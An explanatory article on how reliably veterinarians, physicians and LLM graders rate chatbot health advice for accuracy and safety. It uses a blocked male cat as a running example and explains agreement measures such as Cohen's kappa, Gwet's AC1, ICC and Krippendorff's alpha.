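# How reliable are the people and models that grade medical and veterinary advice for accuracy and safety?

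## What a safety or accuracy rating of medical advice is

A safety or accuracy rating of medical advice is a score that a rater gives to a piece of health advice. Researchers and AI companies use these ratings to report how well chatbots answer questions from patients and pet owners. They collect questions, have the chatbot answer them, and have raters grade each answer with a rubric, the written rules for rating. A rubric contains one or more criteria, such as "tells the owner to seek care today". The rater can be a reviewer, who is a human expert such as a veterinarian, physician or nurse, or a model grader, which is a large language model (LLM) instructed to rate another model's answers. Papers often call grading by a model "LLM-as-a-judge". The published figure is usually an average over many answers.

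Suppose an owner tells a chatbot that his male cat keeps straining in the litter box and passes only drops of urine. The chatbot replies in a few warm, well-organised sentences, recommending more water, a new diet, and a vet visit if nothing improves in two days.

Waiting two days is decent advice for feline idiopathic cystitis, a bladder inflammation of unknown cause. Cats with this disease and no blockage often recover within a week without treatment, according to *Feline lower urinary tract disease (FLUTD)* by the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA). But a cat with a blocked urethra (the tube that carries urine out of the body) strains in the same way while passing little or no urine, and the AVMA warns that without treatment it dies, "often in less than 24 to 48 hours". The charity International Cat Care gives two to three days, and the American College of Veterinary Surgeons,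 in *Urinary Obstruction in Male Cats*, gives three to six days from complete obstruction. Two days of waiting would use up all of the shortest estimate and a good part of the others, and the owner does not know when the blockage began.

The drops do not rule out a blockage either, since *Blocked Cats*, from the University of Illinois, lists small amounts of bloody urine among the early signs. Some cats die even after reaching a vet. *Occurrence and clinical management of urethral obstruction in male cats* (Beeston, Humm and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,108 cases in UK practices and found that 29.6% of the cats died during an episode, about three quarters of them within 48 hours of diagnosis. Most of those deaths were by euthanasia, so the figure reflects owners' and vets' decisions as well as the disease.

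### Accuracy, completeness and safety

Every sentence in the chatbot's reply could be true of cats in general, but the reply leaves out the possibility of a blockage and the instruction to seek veterinary care immediately. Rubrics often have separate criteria for false statements and omissions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 healthcare studies that used model graders, distinguishes factuality (the answer is medically correct and contains no invented claims), completeness (it has no important omissions) and safety (it avoids unsafe or risky content). The cat reply does well on factuality but badly on completeness, and its omissions make it unsafe. Many omissions are harmless. A reply that left out cleaning the litter box, for example, would be incomplete without being unsafe.

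Adding something to an answer can also make it unsafe. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 50 written cases, including a man with a trapped foreskin and signs of failing blood supply. Two chatbots correctly told him to go to the emergency department, but also gave him detailed instructions for fixing the problem by hand. Both of the study's urologists judged these instructions unsafe because failed attempts could delay treatment.

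Accuracy and safety also differ because errors of urgency have unequal consequences. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, point out that too little urgency can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while too much mainly increases the use of healthcare. An accuracy score counts both errors equally. Half of the cases in Cai and colleagues' set were emergencies, so, as they note, a rule of sending everybody to the emergency department would score only 50% for accuracy but miss no emergencies. Because that rule would be useless for triage (sorting patients by urgency), a safety score needs to be reported with an accuracy score.

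### From the owner's question to the published score

Between the owner's message and a published number lie several steps, and each can go wrong without leaving a trace in the number.

A rating depends first on the choice of questions, so a developer could raise a model's safety score by changing the questions and not the model. A question that contains "blocked urethra" is much easier than one that contains "straining" and "drops". *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), a study in human medicine, compared language models on traditional patient vignettes and on vignettes designed to represent a particular use. Average triage accuracy was 57.8% on the traditional set and 67.6% on the representative one, and the score for "safety of advice" rose from 87.1% to 95.6%. Accuracy on emergencies fell from 66.7% to 50.0%, although that difference was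 not statistically significant.

The answer being rated is also only one of many the chatbot could have given. Cai and colleagues put each case to each chatbot three times, in fresh conversations. Depending on the chatbot, all three answers fell into the same triage category for 78% to 96% of cases. In 3 of the 25 emergencies, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended less than emergency care in at least one of its three answers. Someone who collects only one reply to the cat question may happen to get a good one.

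The form of the rubric matters a lot. The simplest is a scale from 1 to 5 for, say, overall quality. It is quick and works for any question, but the rater has to decide what a 4 means. Li and colleagues describe a medical question-answering study with a 1–5 safety rating that covered whether an answer included suitable disclaimers, avoided harmful advice, and recommended consulting a professional where appropriate. The cat reply does recommend a vet, so a rater who has cystitis in mind could give it a 4 in good faith.

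Yes/no criteria break the judgement into smaller questions, and weighted points add a value for each, with negative points for dangerous content. Here is an invented rubric for the cat:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to have the cat seen today | +10 | No |
| Names a blocked urethra as a possibility | +7 | No |
| Asks how much urine the cat is passing | +5 | No |
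| Advises waiting although the cat may be blocked | −8 | Yes |
| Gives correct general advice on water and diet | +2 | Yes |
| Is clear and considerate | +2 | Yes |

If all six lines count equally, with the fourth reworded as "does not advise waiting", the reply passes two of six, or 33%. With the weights, it earns 2 + 2 − 8 = −4 out of a possible 26. Both scores are low because the rubric's writer already knew about blocked cats, and without the first four lines the same reply would get full marks.

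When a grader compares advice with a reference answer, that answer supplies the expert knowledge. *PetQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026), a veterinary test, draws its reference answers from replies about dogs and cats by 23 verified veterinarians on a Korean question-and-answer site. One model grader split the reference and the chatbot's answer into single facts and measured how far they matched. Another rated helpfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing any reference. On the text questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.92 out of 5 for helpfulness but 0.55 out of 1 for factual match.

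In the same paper, Kim and colleagues split 694 of that model's answers to diagnosis questions into those that shared at least part of a condition name with the reference and those that shared none. Helpfulness averaged 4.947 in the first group and 4.929 in the second. Some answers in the second group may have named a reasonable alternative, or the right disease in other words. Still, a gap of 0.018 on a five-point scale means that the helpfulness score hardly depended on whether the model had reached the veterinarian's diagnosis.

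Reference answers also contain errors. A veterinary expert checked 100 of the *PetQA* question-and-answer pairs and found 85 of the answers correct, so a chatbot graded against them can lose marks for a correct answer. Kim and colleagues also used a language model to filter out uninformative answers, including "generic recommendations to visit a clinic". This makes sense for most questions, but it could remove the right answer for the straining cat, because "take him to a clinic now" is almost all of that answer.

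Changing only the raters can also change a chatbot's score. In *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions*, Griot and Ward (2026) showed 201 people two questions from pet owners, each with one answer from a veterinarian and one from ChatGPT, without revealing which was which. Members of the public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers higher than veterinarians and veterinary students did, but the two groups' ratings of the veterinarian's answers did not differ significantly.

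Specialists can spot the problem in a reply like the one about the cat. One of Cai and colleagues' cases was a 58-year-old man with diabetes, numbness and swelling around the perineum, and a low fever, which together suggest Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection of the soft tissue. Claude recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow" and emergency care only if the fever passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed real pain. Both urologists judged that this could falsely reassure him, but each had more than ten years in the specialty, and specialists with that much experience are scarce.

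Researchers use models as graders mainly because expert reviewers are scarce. Expert review is slow and expensive, as Li and colleagues note, and the older automatic measures count overlapping words, which has little to do with medical correctness. There are also far more answers than a panel can read. *PetQA* tested eighteen models on 2,000 text questions and eleven of them on 2,000 questions with images, which makes 58,000 answers before any repeat runs. Li and colleagues found 7 healthcare studies with model graders from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

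An average score can hide a dangerous answer. If the cat reply gets a 5 on seven criteria and a 1 on urgency, its mean is still 4.5. The same problem occurs in Cai and colleagues' data. Their urologists scored each answer on up to eight five-point criteria and separately rated the severity of any medical error. Mean quality ranged from 3.68 to 4.15 across the six chatbots, but 28 of the 900 answers (3.1%) contained an error that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, had the best quality score and five dangerous answers, while Qwen 3.8-MAX scored 3.74 and had one. The differences in dangerous errors were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that Qwen is safer, but a reader could not have identified any of the 28 dangerous answers from the quality averages. Cai and colleagues themselves warn that equal weighting may hide critical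 safety errors.

The claim drawn from the ratings comes last. In Griot and Ward's survey, 68% of participants preferred ChatGPT's answers, and 88% trusted them, compared with 80% for the veterinarian's. But the survey used two questions and one veterinarian, only 58 of the 201 participants were members of the public, and nobody assessed whether the answers were accurate. The results therefore don't show that pet owners get better advice from ChatGPT, though it would be easy to conclude that they do. Griot and Ward state these limits, but a headline would probably omit them.

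### Reliability and validity

A rating's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same answer agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, here accuracy or the risk of harm.

Two veterinarians could both rate the cat reply 4 out of 5 for safety and both be wrong, since the cat may die before the two days are up. They may both have assumed cystitis, which the AVMA calls the most common cause of such signs in cats under ten, or the rubric may have had no line about urgency. A third veterinarian with the same training and rubric would most likely give it a 4 too. Reliability does limit validity, because if one rater marks an answer safe and another marks it unsafe, one of them must be mistaken, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that the ratings are correct.

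In Cai and colleagues' study, the two urologists' overall quality scores matched almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.965, where 1 is complete agreement), but this composite score may hide critical safety errors. To test validity, researchers need a reference standard, which is a judgement or outcome from outside the rating that they can compare it with. For the cat, that could be the judgement of a panel of emergency veterinarians or a record of what happened to him.

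### Why veterinary advice is a hard case

Veterinary reviewers may have to judge advice about many species, while physicians judge it for only one. A seemingly minor detail, such as the animal's sex, can also reverse a veterinary rating. Blockage of the urethra occurs almost exclusively in males, so the chatbot's reply would have been far less dangerous if the owner had written about a female cat. Veterinary test material is also limited. Kim and colleagues describe earlier veterinary benchmarks as containing only multiple-choice questions, and their own covers only dogs and cats.

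Veterinary patients also cannot speak, so triage tools rely on owners to describe the symptoms that determine urgency, according to *AI applications in veterinary digital health* (2026), a survey of the field. Owners can misread these symptoms. For example, the AVMA warns that a straining cat may look constipated. Many owners also lack the knowledge to choose suitable search terms, according to *To see or not to see the vet* (2026), a study of UK dog owners. If the owner of the blocked cat asks about constipation and gets a correct answer to that question, a rater who sees only the text has no reason to rate it inaccurate.

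Reviewers of veterinary advice often have less guidance to consult when they are unsure. Cai and colleagues could draw their topics from European urology guidelines and cite a current one when discussing the gangrene case. For blocked cats, Beeston and colleagues describe "limited standardization of treatment options", with varying recommendations on how long to leave a catheter in and controversy over drugs that relax the urethra. This affects how reviewers grade a longer answer that also discusses treatment, since two competent veterinarians may have learned to treat the condition differently, but it doesn't cast doubt on the advice to go to a vet at once.

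## How agreement between raters is measured

Suppose two veterinarians read the same 200 chatbot answers to pet owners and mark each one safe or unsafe. Each vet marks 10 answers unsafe, but only 4 answers are on both lists:

| | Second vet: unsafe | Second vet: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vet: unsafe | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First vet: safe | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The vets and their numbers are made up. The studies of chatbot answers in this section all come from human medicine.

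The agreement between the two vets could be reported as 94%, 0.93, 0.68, 40% or 0.37, depending on the measure, and all five figures would be correct. Papers often give only one or two of these measures, so it helps to know how each one works.

### Five numbers from one table

Percent agreement is the share of answers that both raters labeled the same way, here (4 + 184) / 200 = 94%. It is easy to understand and works with any number of labels. But 184 of the 188 agreements are answers that neither vet flagged. If each vet had flagged ten answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 181 of the 200, because most answers would have been flagged by neither.

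Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out this expected agreement. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

You get C, the agreement expected by chance, by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products. Here, that is 0.05 × 0.05 for unsafe plus 0.95 × 0.95 for safe, or 0.905. The vets' actual agreement was 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. This means they agreed on 7 more answers than expected by chance, out of a possible 19 more. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

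*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes an objection to this idea of chance, which is that Cohen's C treats both raters as guessing on every case, and experts don't do that. Two vets may call 95% of answers safe because 95% are safe, but kappa gives them no credit for that expertise.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which uses kappa's formula with a different C. Gwet's reasoning was that raters guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases must be few when nearly all the ratings carry the same label. With two labels, C = 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the raters marked unsafe. With more labels, C is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one, where p is the average share of answers given each label. For the two vets, C = 2 × 0.05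 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

The two values of C, 0.905 and 0.095, add up to 1, as they always do when there are two labels and both raters use each label at the same rate as each other. This explains most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.93, because when ratings are this lopsided, Cohen's formula counts nearly all of the possible agreement as luck and Gwet's counts almost none of it.

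A simpler option is to ignore the 184 answers that neither vet flagged and measure agreement on the unsafe label alone. This is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, or (2 × 4) / (10 + 10) = 40%. The same calculation for the safe label gives 97%. This measure doesn't correct for chance, but that hardly matters here, since two random lists of ten would share only about 5% of their flags. The bigger weakness is the small number of flagged answers. The second vet flagged 4 of the first vet's 10, and a 95% confidence interval around 4 out of 10 runs from about 17% to 69%.

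Macro F1 comes from machine learning, where researchers usually score a model against labels that they take to be correct. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to score models that searched discharge letters for immune-related side effects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flags are right) and recall (how many of the cases are flagged). With the first vet as the reference, the second has a precision and recall of 4/10, so F1 for "unsafe" is 0.40. This matches the 40% above and would be the same with the second vet as the reference. F1 for "safe" is 0.97, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.68. The rare label therefore counts for half of the result instead of a twentieth. But a reader who sees only 0.68 can't tell that the raters agreed poorly on "unsafe", the label that matters.

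### Which number matters for safety

Trying these measures on worse raters makes it easier to choose between them. In the middle column below, the two vets still flag ten answers each, but none of the same ones. In the last column, a rater who marks every answer safe replaces the second vet.

| Measure | 4 flags in common | No flags in common | Second rater marks everything safe |
|---|---|---|---|
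| Percent agreement | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The rater that never flags anything has the highest percent agreement and AC1 of the three. Someone who chose a model grader by either measure could end up with one that does the same.

In a safety review, the negative kappa in the middle column above is the right warning, because the two vets never agreed on which answer is dangerous. An AC1 of 0.89 would not show this. Papers on agreement statistics usually treat a low kappa like this as a flaw in the statistic. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes a "paradox" in which kappa stays low although the raters agree on most cases, because one label is far more common than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through several such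 tables. In the most extreme, the raters agree on only one of the two labels, as in the middle column, and kappa is negative while AC1 stays very close to percent agreement. That may be a good argument for AC1 when both labels matter about equally.

A defect of kappa is that it depends on how common unsafe answers are. Suppose two raters each flag 90% of the unsafe answers (their sensitivity) and pass 95% of the safe ones (their specificity), and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are unsafe, the raters will agree on 86% of answers, with a kappa of 0.72. If only 5% are unsafe, the same raters will agree on 90% of answers, but kappa drops to 0.41, while AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Agreement on the unsafe label falls from 86% to 46%, because more than half of each rater's flags are false alarms.

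A kappa of 0.41 in one study and 0.72 in another could come from equally good reviewers, and switching to AC1 doesn't make the studies comparable either. For safety, the most useful single figure is probably agreement on the unsafe label, since it shows how often a second reviewer would agree with a flag. Studies should report it with the number of flags, and preferably with the full two-by-two table, from which readers can calculate the other agreement measures.

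Reporting AC1 alongside percent agreement may not make clear why the two differ. In one task, Xu and colleagues had two clinicians rate discharge notes that models had rewritten for patients. On safety, AC1 was low or negative for several models, although percent agreement was moderate. Xu and colleagues attributed this to skewed ratings, but skew lowers Gwet's estimate of chance agreement (C), which brings AC1 closer to percent agreement. It seems more likely that the two clinicians used the labels fairly evenly and often disagreed.

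### Scales, panels and missing ratings

Many rubrics use a scale instead of two labels, and then the size of a disagreement matters. One reviewer's 5 against another's 4 is a quibble, while a 5 against a 1 is a different opinion of the answer. Cohen's weighted kappa takes this into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement between two raters gets a weight before the disagreements are added up. Linear weights equal the number of steps between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 1 count four times as much as scores of 5 and 4. Quadratic weights equal the square of that number, so scores of 5 and 1 count sixteen times as much.

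Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, used quadratic weights. Two oral surgeons rated 120 chatbot answers about complications of wisdom-tooth surgery. On a 0–3 score for how completely an answer covered treatment, they gave identical scores 94.2% of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.826. The weakness of weighted kappa is that somebody has to choose the weights, and the two common choices, linear and quadratic, penalize disagreements of the same size equally wherever they fall on the scale. On a safety scale, however, the step from 3 to 2 may matter more than the others if it separates a clumsy answer from a dangerous one.

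Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. Five raters form ten pairs, so six pairs agree in a 4–1 vote and four agree in a 3–2 vote. A is now the average share of pairs that agree, C is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings, and the rest of Cohen's formula stays the same. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians marked 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease safe or unsafe, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same method gave a kappa of 0.842 on 220 answers for parents about vitamin D deficiency.

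Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, depends on how frequent each label is. With more than two labels, it can be decent overall but poor for one label. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which proposes a generalised version of Fleiss' kappa, recommends calculating and checking kappa for each label.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters, for labels or scores, and when some ratings are missing. This suits a project in which a dozen vets each read a different part of the answers. For the 200 answers, alpha is 0.37, so it has the same problem with rare labels.

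Alpha still requires at least two ratings for some of the answers. In another of Xu and colleagues' tasks, four clinicians rated translations of discharge letters, and no two of them read the same letter. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the clinicians' average scores and counted identical averages as perfect consensus. Clinicians could get a perfect result on this measure even if they would have disagreed about every letter, as long as they were equally strict overall.

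### One reviewer or the average of five

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = V / (V + R + E)

The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is V / (V + R + E), where V is the variance between answers, R is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and E is the remaining variance. The consistency version leaves out R. If one vet scores three answers 5, 4 and 3 and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 3 and 2, the consistency ICC is 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67.

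Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC, because a clearly higher consistency ICC is a sign of systematic bias. This bias matters a lot in safety ratings. If scores below 3 mean "unsafe", a strict vet can flag an answer that a more lenient vet passes, even when the two rank all the answers identically.

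Researchers also have to say whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several. Averaging over k raters divides the variance from R and E by k, so the average is always more reliable than a single score (unless the single ICC is already 1, or is zero or below). The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain, where r is the ICC for one rater:

ICC for the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

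The accuracy scores in Yu and colleagues' paper had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.647 for a single rater. For the average of five raters' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 0.902, which matches the figure in the paper.

The second check comes from Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*. Five rheumatologists rated the answers of three chatbots and Google Search to 80 questions from patient organisations. The single-rater ICC was 0.109. For the average of five raters, the formula gives 0.545 / 1.436 = 0.38, and the published value is 0.379. At that single-rater ICC, the average rating would need 25 rheumatologists to reach an ICC of 0.75 and 74 to reach 0.90.

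With enough raters, the averaged ICC is high for almost any single-rater ICC. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of information with a single-rater ICC of 0.31 and an averaged ICC of 0.99.

Single-rater and averaged ICCs are easy to mix up when comparing papers. Shi and colleagues report 0.901 for accuracy, and Yu and colleagues report 0.902, but the first figure is for a single rater and the second is for the average of five. One of Shi and colleagues' raters was therefore about as reliable as the average of all five in Yu and colleagues' kidney study. Karaca and colleagues give only averaged ICCs for overall quality, between 0.904 and 0.930 for their two surgeons. Reversing the formula gives roughly 0.82 to 0.87 for one surgeon.

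The appropriate intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on how many raters contribute to each score. The averaged ICC measures the reliability of a published score that is the mean of five reviewers' ratings. If a company hires one vet to check answers with the same rubric, the single-rater ICC applies. Neither ICC accounts for mistakes that all the raters share.

Training is one possible reason the rheumatologists did so much worse than the kidney specialists. Yu and colleagues' raters had a 90-minute training session and practised on 30 answers, while Kremer and colleagues' raters got no instruction in rating.

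The other possible reason is that the answers differed little in quality. On a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 inadequate, the average correctness scores in Kremer and colleagues' study all fell between 1.23 and 1.98. The ICC falls when V falls, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose R and E together are 0.3. If the answers vary a lot and V is 0.9, the ICC is 0.75. If the answers are all fairly good and V is only 0.1, the ICC for the same raters is 0.25. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

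The study still has some value despite its low ICC. Averages over 80 questions can be fairly stable even when single scores are noisy, and the physicians ranked Gemini first for 63% of questions. But the score of any one answer is very weak evidence of its quality. Kremer and colleagues conclude that all the systems "may be considered potentially safe tools" under the conditions tested. The study gives weak support for that conclusion, because the physicians rated correctness, empathy and clarity but had no separate criterion for harm.

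### Rare events and ceilings

In Karaca and colleagues' study, the two surgeons agreed perfectly on which answers contained potentially harmful advice, with a kappa of 1.000. Both flagged the same answer out of 120, which recommended immediately stopping the blood thinner warfarin before it mentioned consulting the prescriber. If one surgeon had missed it, they would still have agreed on 99.2% of the answers, but kappa would have been 0.

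Before a safety re-audit of the answers, kappa could not be calculated for this criterion because all the ratings were the same. In that case A and C are both 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kappa was also undefined for recognising the complication, where all 120 answers passed. Karaca and colleagues treat a missing kappa as impossible to estimate, not as perfect, and warn that the value of 1.000 does not establish robust reliability.

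Shi and colleagues' kappa of 0.842 is based on more unsafe answers, 20 out of 220, but its confidence interval still runs from 0.746 to 0.913. If the five raters used the unsafe label about as often as the majority verdict did, two raters disagreed on about 2.6% of answers on average, which means roughly 10 to 14 answers had a split vote. The same calculation for Yu and colleagues gives 13 to 19 split votes, in a study with 30 unsafe answers. So even with a kappa of about 0.85, there was around one split vote for every two answers that the panel called unsafe.

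The small numbers in these studies also limit conclusions about the chatbots. In the vitamin D study, the safest chatbot gave 2 unsafe answers and the least safe gave 6. The difference was not statistically significant, but Shi and colleagues caution against concluding that the chatbots are equally safe.

Kappa can also be low when most scores are near the maximum. In *Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, Tunçekin and Aktaş (2026) put 105 questions about kidney stones to four models. Two urologists scored the answers 0, 1 or 2 for how well they followed the European guideline, and settled their differences by discussion. The models' final average scores were all between 1.81 and 1.87, and no answer got a 0. Before the discussion, the urologists' kappa was only 0.284 to 0.324, depending on the model.

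If each urologist gave full marks about as often as the final consensus did, a kappa of 0.3 means that they agreed on about 81% of the 420 scores and disagreed on around 80. That is more than the roughly 67 scores that ended up below full marks.

Yet the paper also reports correlations of 0.862 to 0.964 between each model's scores and the expert consensus, and presents them as a sign of close alignment with expert judgement. It's unclear what these correlations compare, because the methods section describes only the urologists' scores. Both the models' scores and the consensus may therefore come from the same urologists' ratings. The correlation for Claude also differs between the abstract (0.94) and the results section (0.964).

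Even with two properly separate sets of scores, a high correlation with a consensus would not make up for the low kappa. The consensus gives one score per answer, without showing whether the raters disagreed. Two other urologists might have settled the same 80 disputes differently. A correlation is also unaffected by constant differences in strictness, like the one between the two vets who scored 5, 4, 3 and 4, 3, 2.

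### "Substantial", "excellent" and other labels

Most papers describe their coefficients with words such as "moderate". The best-known scale for kappa is by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its levels as slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21–0.40), moderate (0.41–0.60), substantial (0.61–0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

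On the Landis and Koch scale, the two vets' agreement on the 200 answers is "fair" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable, so the Landis and Koch labels should not be used for AC1. Some researchers still apply one set of labels to both, as in *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, on a Norwegian register of tonsil operations.

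The labels for ICC values are even less consistent. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, a guideline by Koo and Li labels values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* cites the same guideline for different cutoffs, in which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 is excellent. Yu and colleagues' single-rater ICC of 0.647 for accuracy is therefore moderate by the first set of cutoffs and good by the second.

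Authors don't always follow either list. Kremer and colleagues call their 0.379 "moderate", although it is poor on both lists. Yu and colleagues call their kappa of 0.854 "substantial", which is one grade lower than it gets on Landis and Koch's list.

A more serious objection is that the cut-offs are unrelated to what happens to the patient. A kappa of 0.7 gets the same label when raters judge an answer's tone as when they judge whether a cat needs a vet that day. It would be more useful to report how many decisions the raters would make differently. Suppose the first of the two vets screens 10,000 chatbot answers alone and flags 500. If the pattern from the 200 answers holds, the second vet would have passed 300 of those 500 and flagged another 300 that the first vet let through to the owners.

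## How well veterinary reviewers agree

Veterinarians agree closely on whether a cat's record mentions vomiting, but much less on how dangerous a wrong statement about its treatment would be. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how well reviewers agree on whether a chatbot's reply to a pet owner is safe, which is the judgement that matters most here. This section therefore uses evidence from related tasks, which range from needing hardly any clinical judgement to needing a great deal. The studies are veterinary unless otherwise stated.

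### Facts in a patient record

In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* (Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues, 2025), three veterinarians with at most two years' experience and two students read the history notes of 250 cats from a university referral hospital in California. For each cat, they independently marked true or false for whether the notes mentioned each of six current or recent signs: poor appetite, vomiting, weight loss, diarrhoea, constipation and excessive appetite. Kappa averaged 0.80 over the ten possible pairs of reviewers.

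That is good agreement, but the task is among the easiest a reviewer can be given, and the readers still disagreed on some records. Wulcan and colleagues examined why when they compared GPT-4o's answers with the majority vote of the five readers. GPT-4o differed from the majority on 43 of 1,500 questions, and on 35 of those at least one reader had given the same answer as GPT-4o. On 22 the readers had split 3–2, so if one reader in the majority had voted the other way, GPT-4o's answer would have been counted as correct.

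In 32 of the 43 cases, the people and the model cited the same passage but interpreted it differently. Most of these disagreements were about timing. One cat had been "polyphagic" (eating too much) at an earlier visit but was "eating less" after treatment, and the readers disagreed about whether the sign still counted. The instructions left "recent" undefined because in early trials an exact cut-off had led to intermittent signs being missed. The other ten disagreements were about whether a borderline sign counted, as with a cat that had passed one hard, crusty stool with a softer outer layer. Some of the remaining 11 cases involved unambiguous records, which suggests that a reader had missed a sentence.

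Wulcan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for human reviewers alongside 0.98 for GPT-4o. But the GPT-4o figure measures agreement between repeated runs of one model, so it should be compared with how consistently one veterinarian rates the same records on two readings.

### Signs on an animal

The Feline Grimace Scale measures pain in cats from five features (ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head position), each scored 0, 1 or 2 with the help of a manual. In Evangelista and Steagall's *Agreement and reliability of the Feline Grimace Scale* (2021), five veterinarians, five students, five nurses and five cat owners used it to score 100 photographs. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) among the veterinarians was 0.86. When they rescored ten of the photographs a week later, their agreement with their own earlier scores was 0.91, so much of the difference between veterinarians may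 be variation that a single veterinarian also shows from week to week.

| Five raters in each group | Whole scale (ICC) | Whiskers | Muzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarians | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Nurses | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Cat owners | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The owners reached 0.80 using only the manual, so much of the agreement seems to come from the scale itself. But two items, muzzle tension and whisker position, are less reliable than the whole-scale figure suggests. Both are hard to see in a flat, frontal photo, and fur colour can obscure them.

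The study's conditions also favoured high agreement. Evangelista and Steagall discarded poor-quality images and faces that weren't aligned with the camera. About 40% of the remaining photographs showed cats in some pain, and that spread raises the ICC. The five veterinarians all had experience with animal pain studies or with this scale in the researchers' laboratory, so they shared more background than most panels do.

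Agreement was lower for photographs of dogs' mouths. *Evaluation of large language models for clinical sign-based oral assessment in dogs* (Kocaman, Yanmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared novice veterinarians with the consensus of an expert panel on 60 photographs and nine signs. Kappa was 0.577 for calculus (hardened plaque) and 0.378 for pigmentation. For broken teeth, the novices and all four language models did no better than chance. The abstract doesn't report how well the experts agreed before reaching consensus. If they also disagreed about the broken teeth, the chance-level result is due more to the photographs than to the novices' ability.

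On the Landis and Koch scale, those two kappas are "moderate" and "fair". On the scale in *Rater agreement of visual lameness assessment in horses during lungeing*, for which 86 equine veterinarians judged videos, they would be "good" and "acceptable". The lameness researchers dropped another eight veterinarians who kept recommending examining a different leg first from the one they had just called lame. The researchers suspected that these eight weren't following the survey's instructions.

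### How much harm a wrong claim could do

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a safety rating. Two of the four researchers work for PrimVeterinary, a company with a question-answering system for veterinarians, and the European Union and Charles University in Prague paid for part of the research. Six language models answered 67 questions adapted from real queries to that system, quoting research papers in their answers. The researchers took 1,200 passages from the answers and had a model split them into 4,986 separate claims.

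Eighteen annotators then rated the claims. Six were practitioners with at least three years' experience, and twelve were students or recent graduates. Three people rated each claim, including at least one practitioner.

In one task, the annotators decided whether the quoted excerpts supported the claim, regardless of whether the claim was true. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.623. Since the annotators found almost half of the claims unsupported, this alpha means that two of them gave opposite answers on roughly one claim in five.

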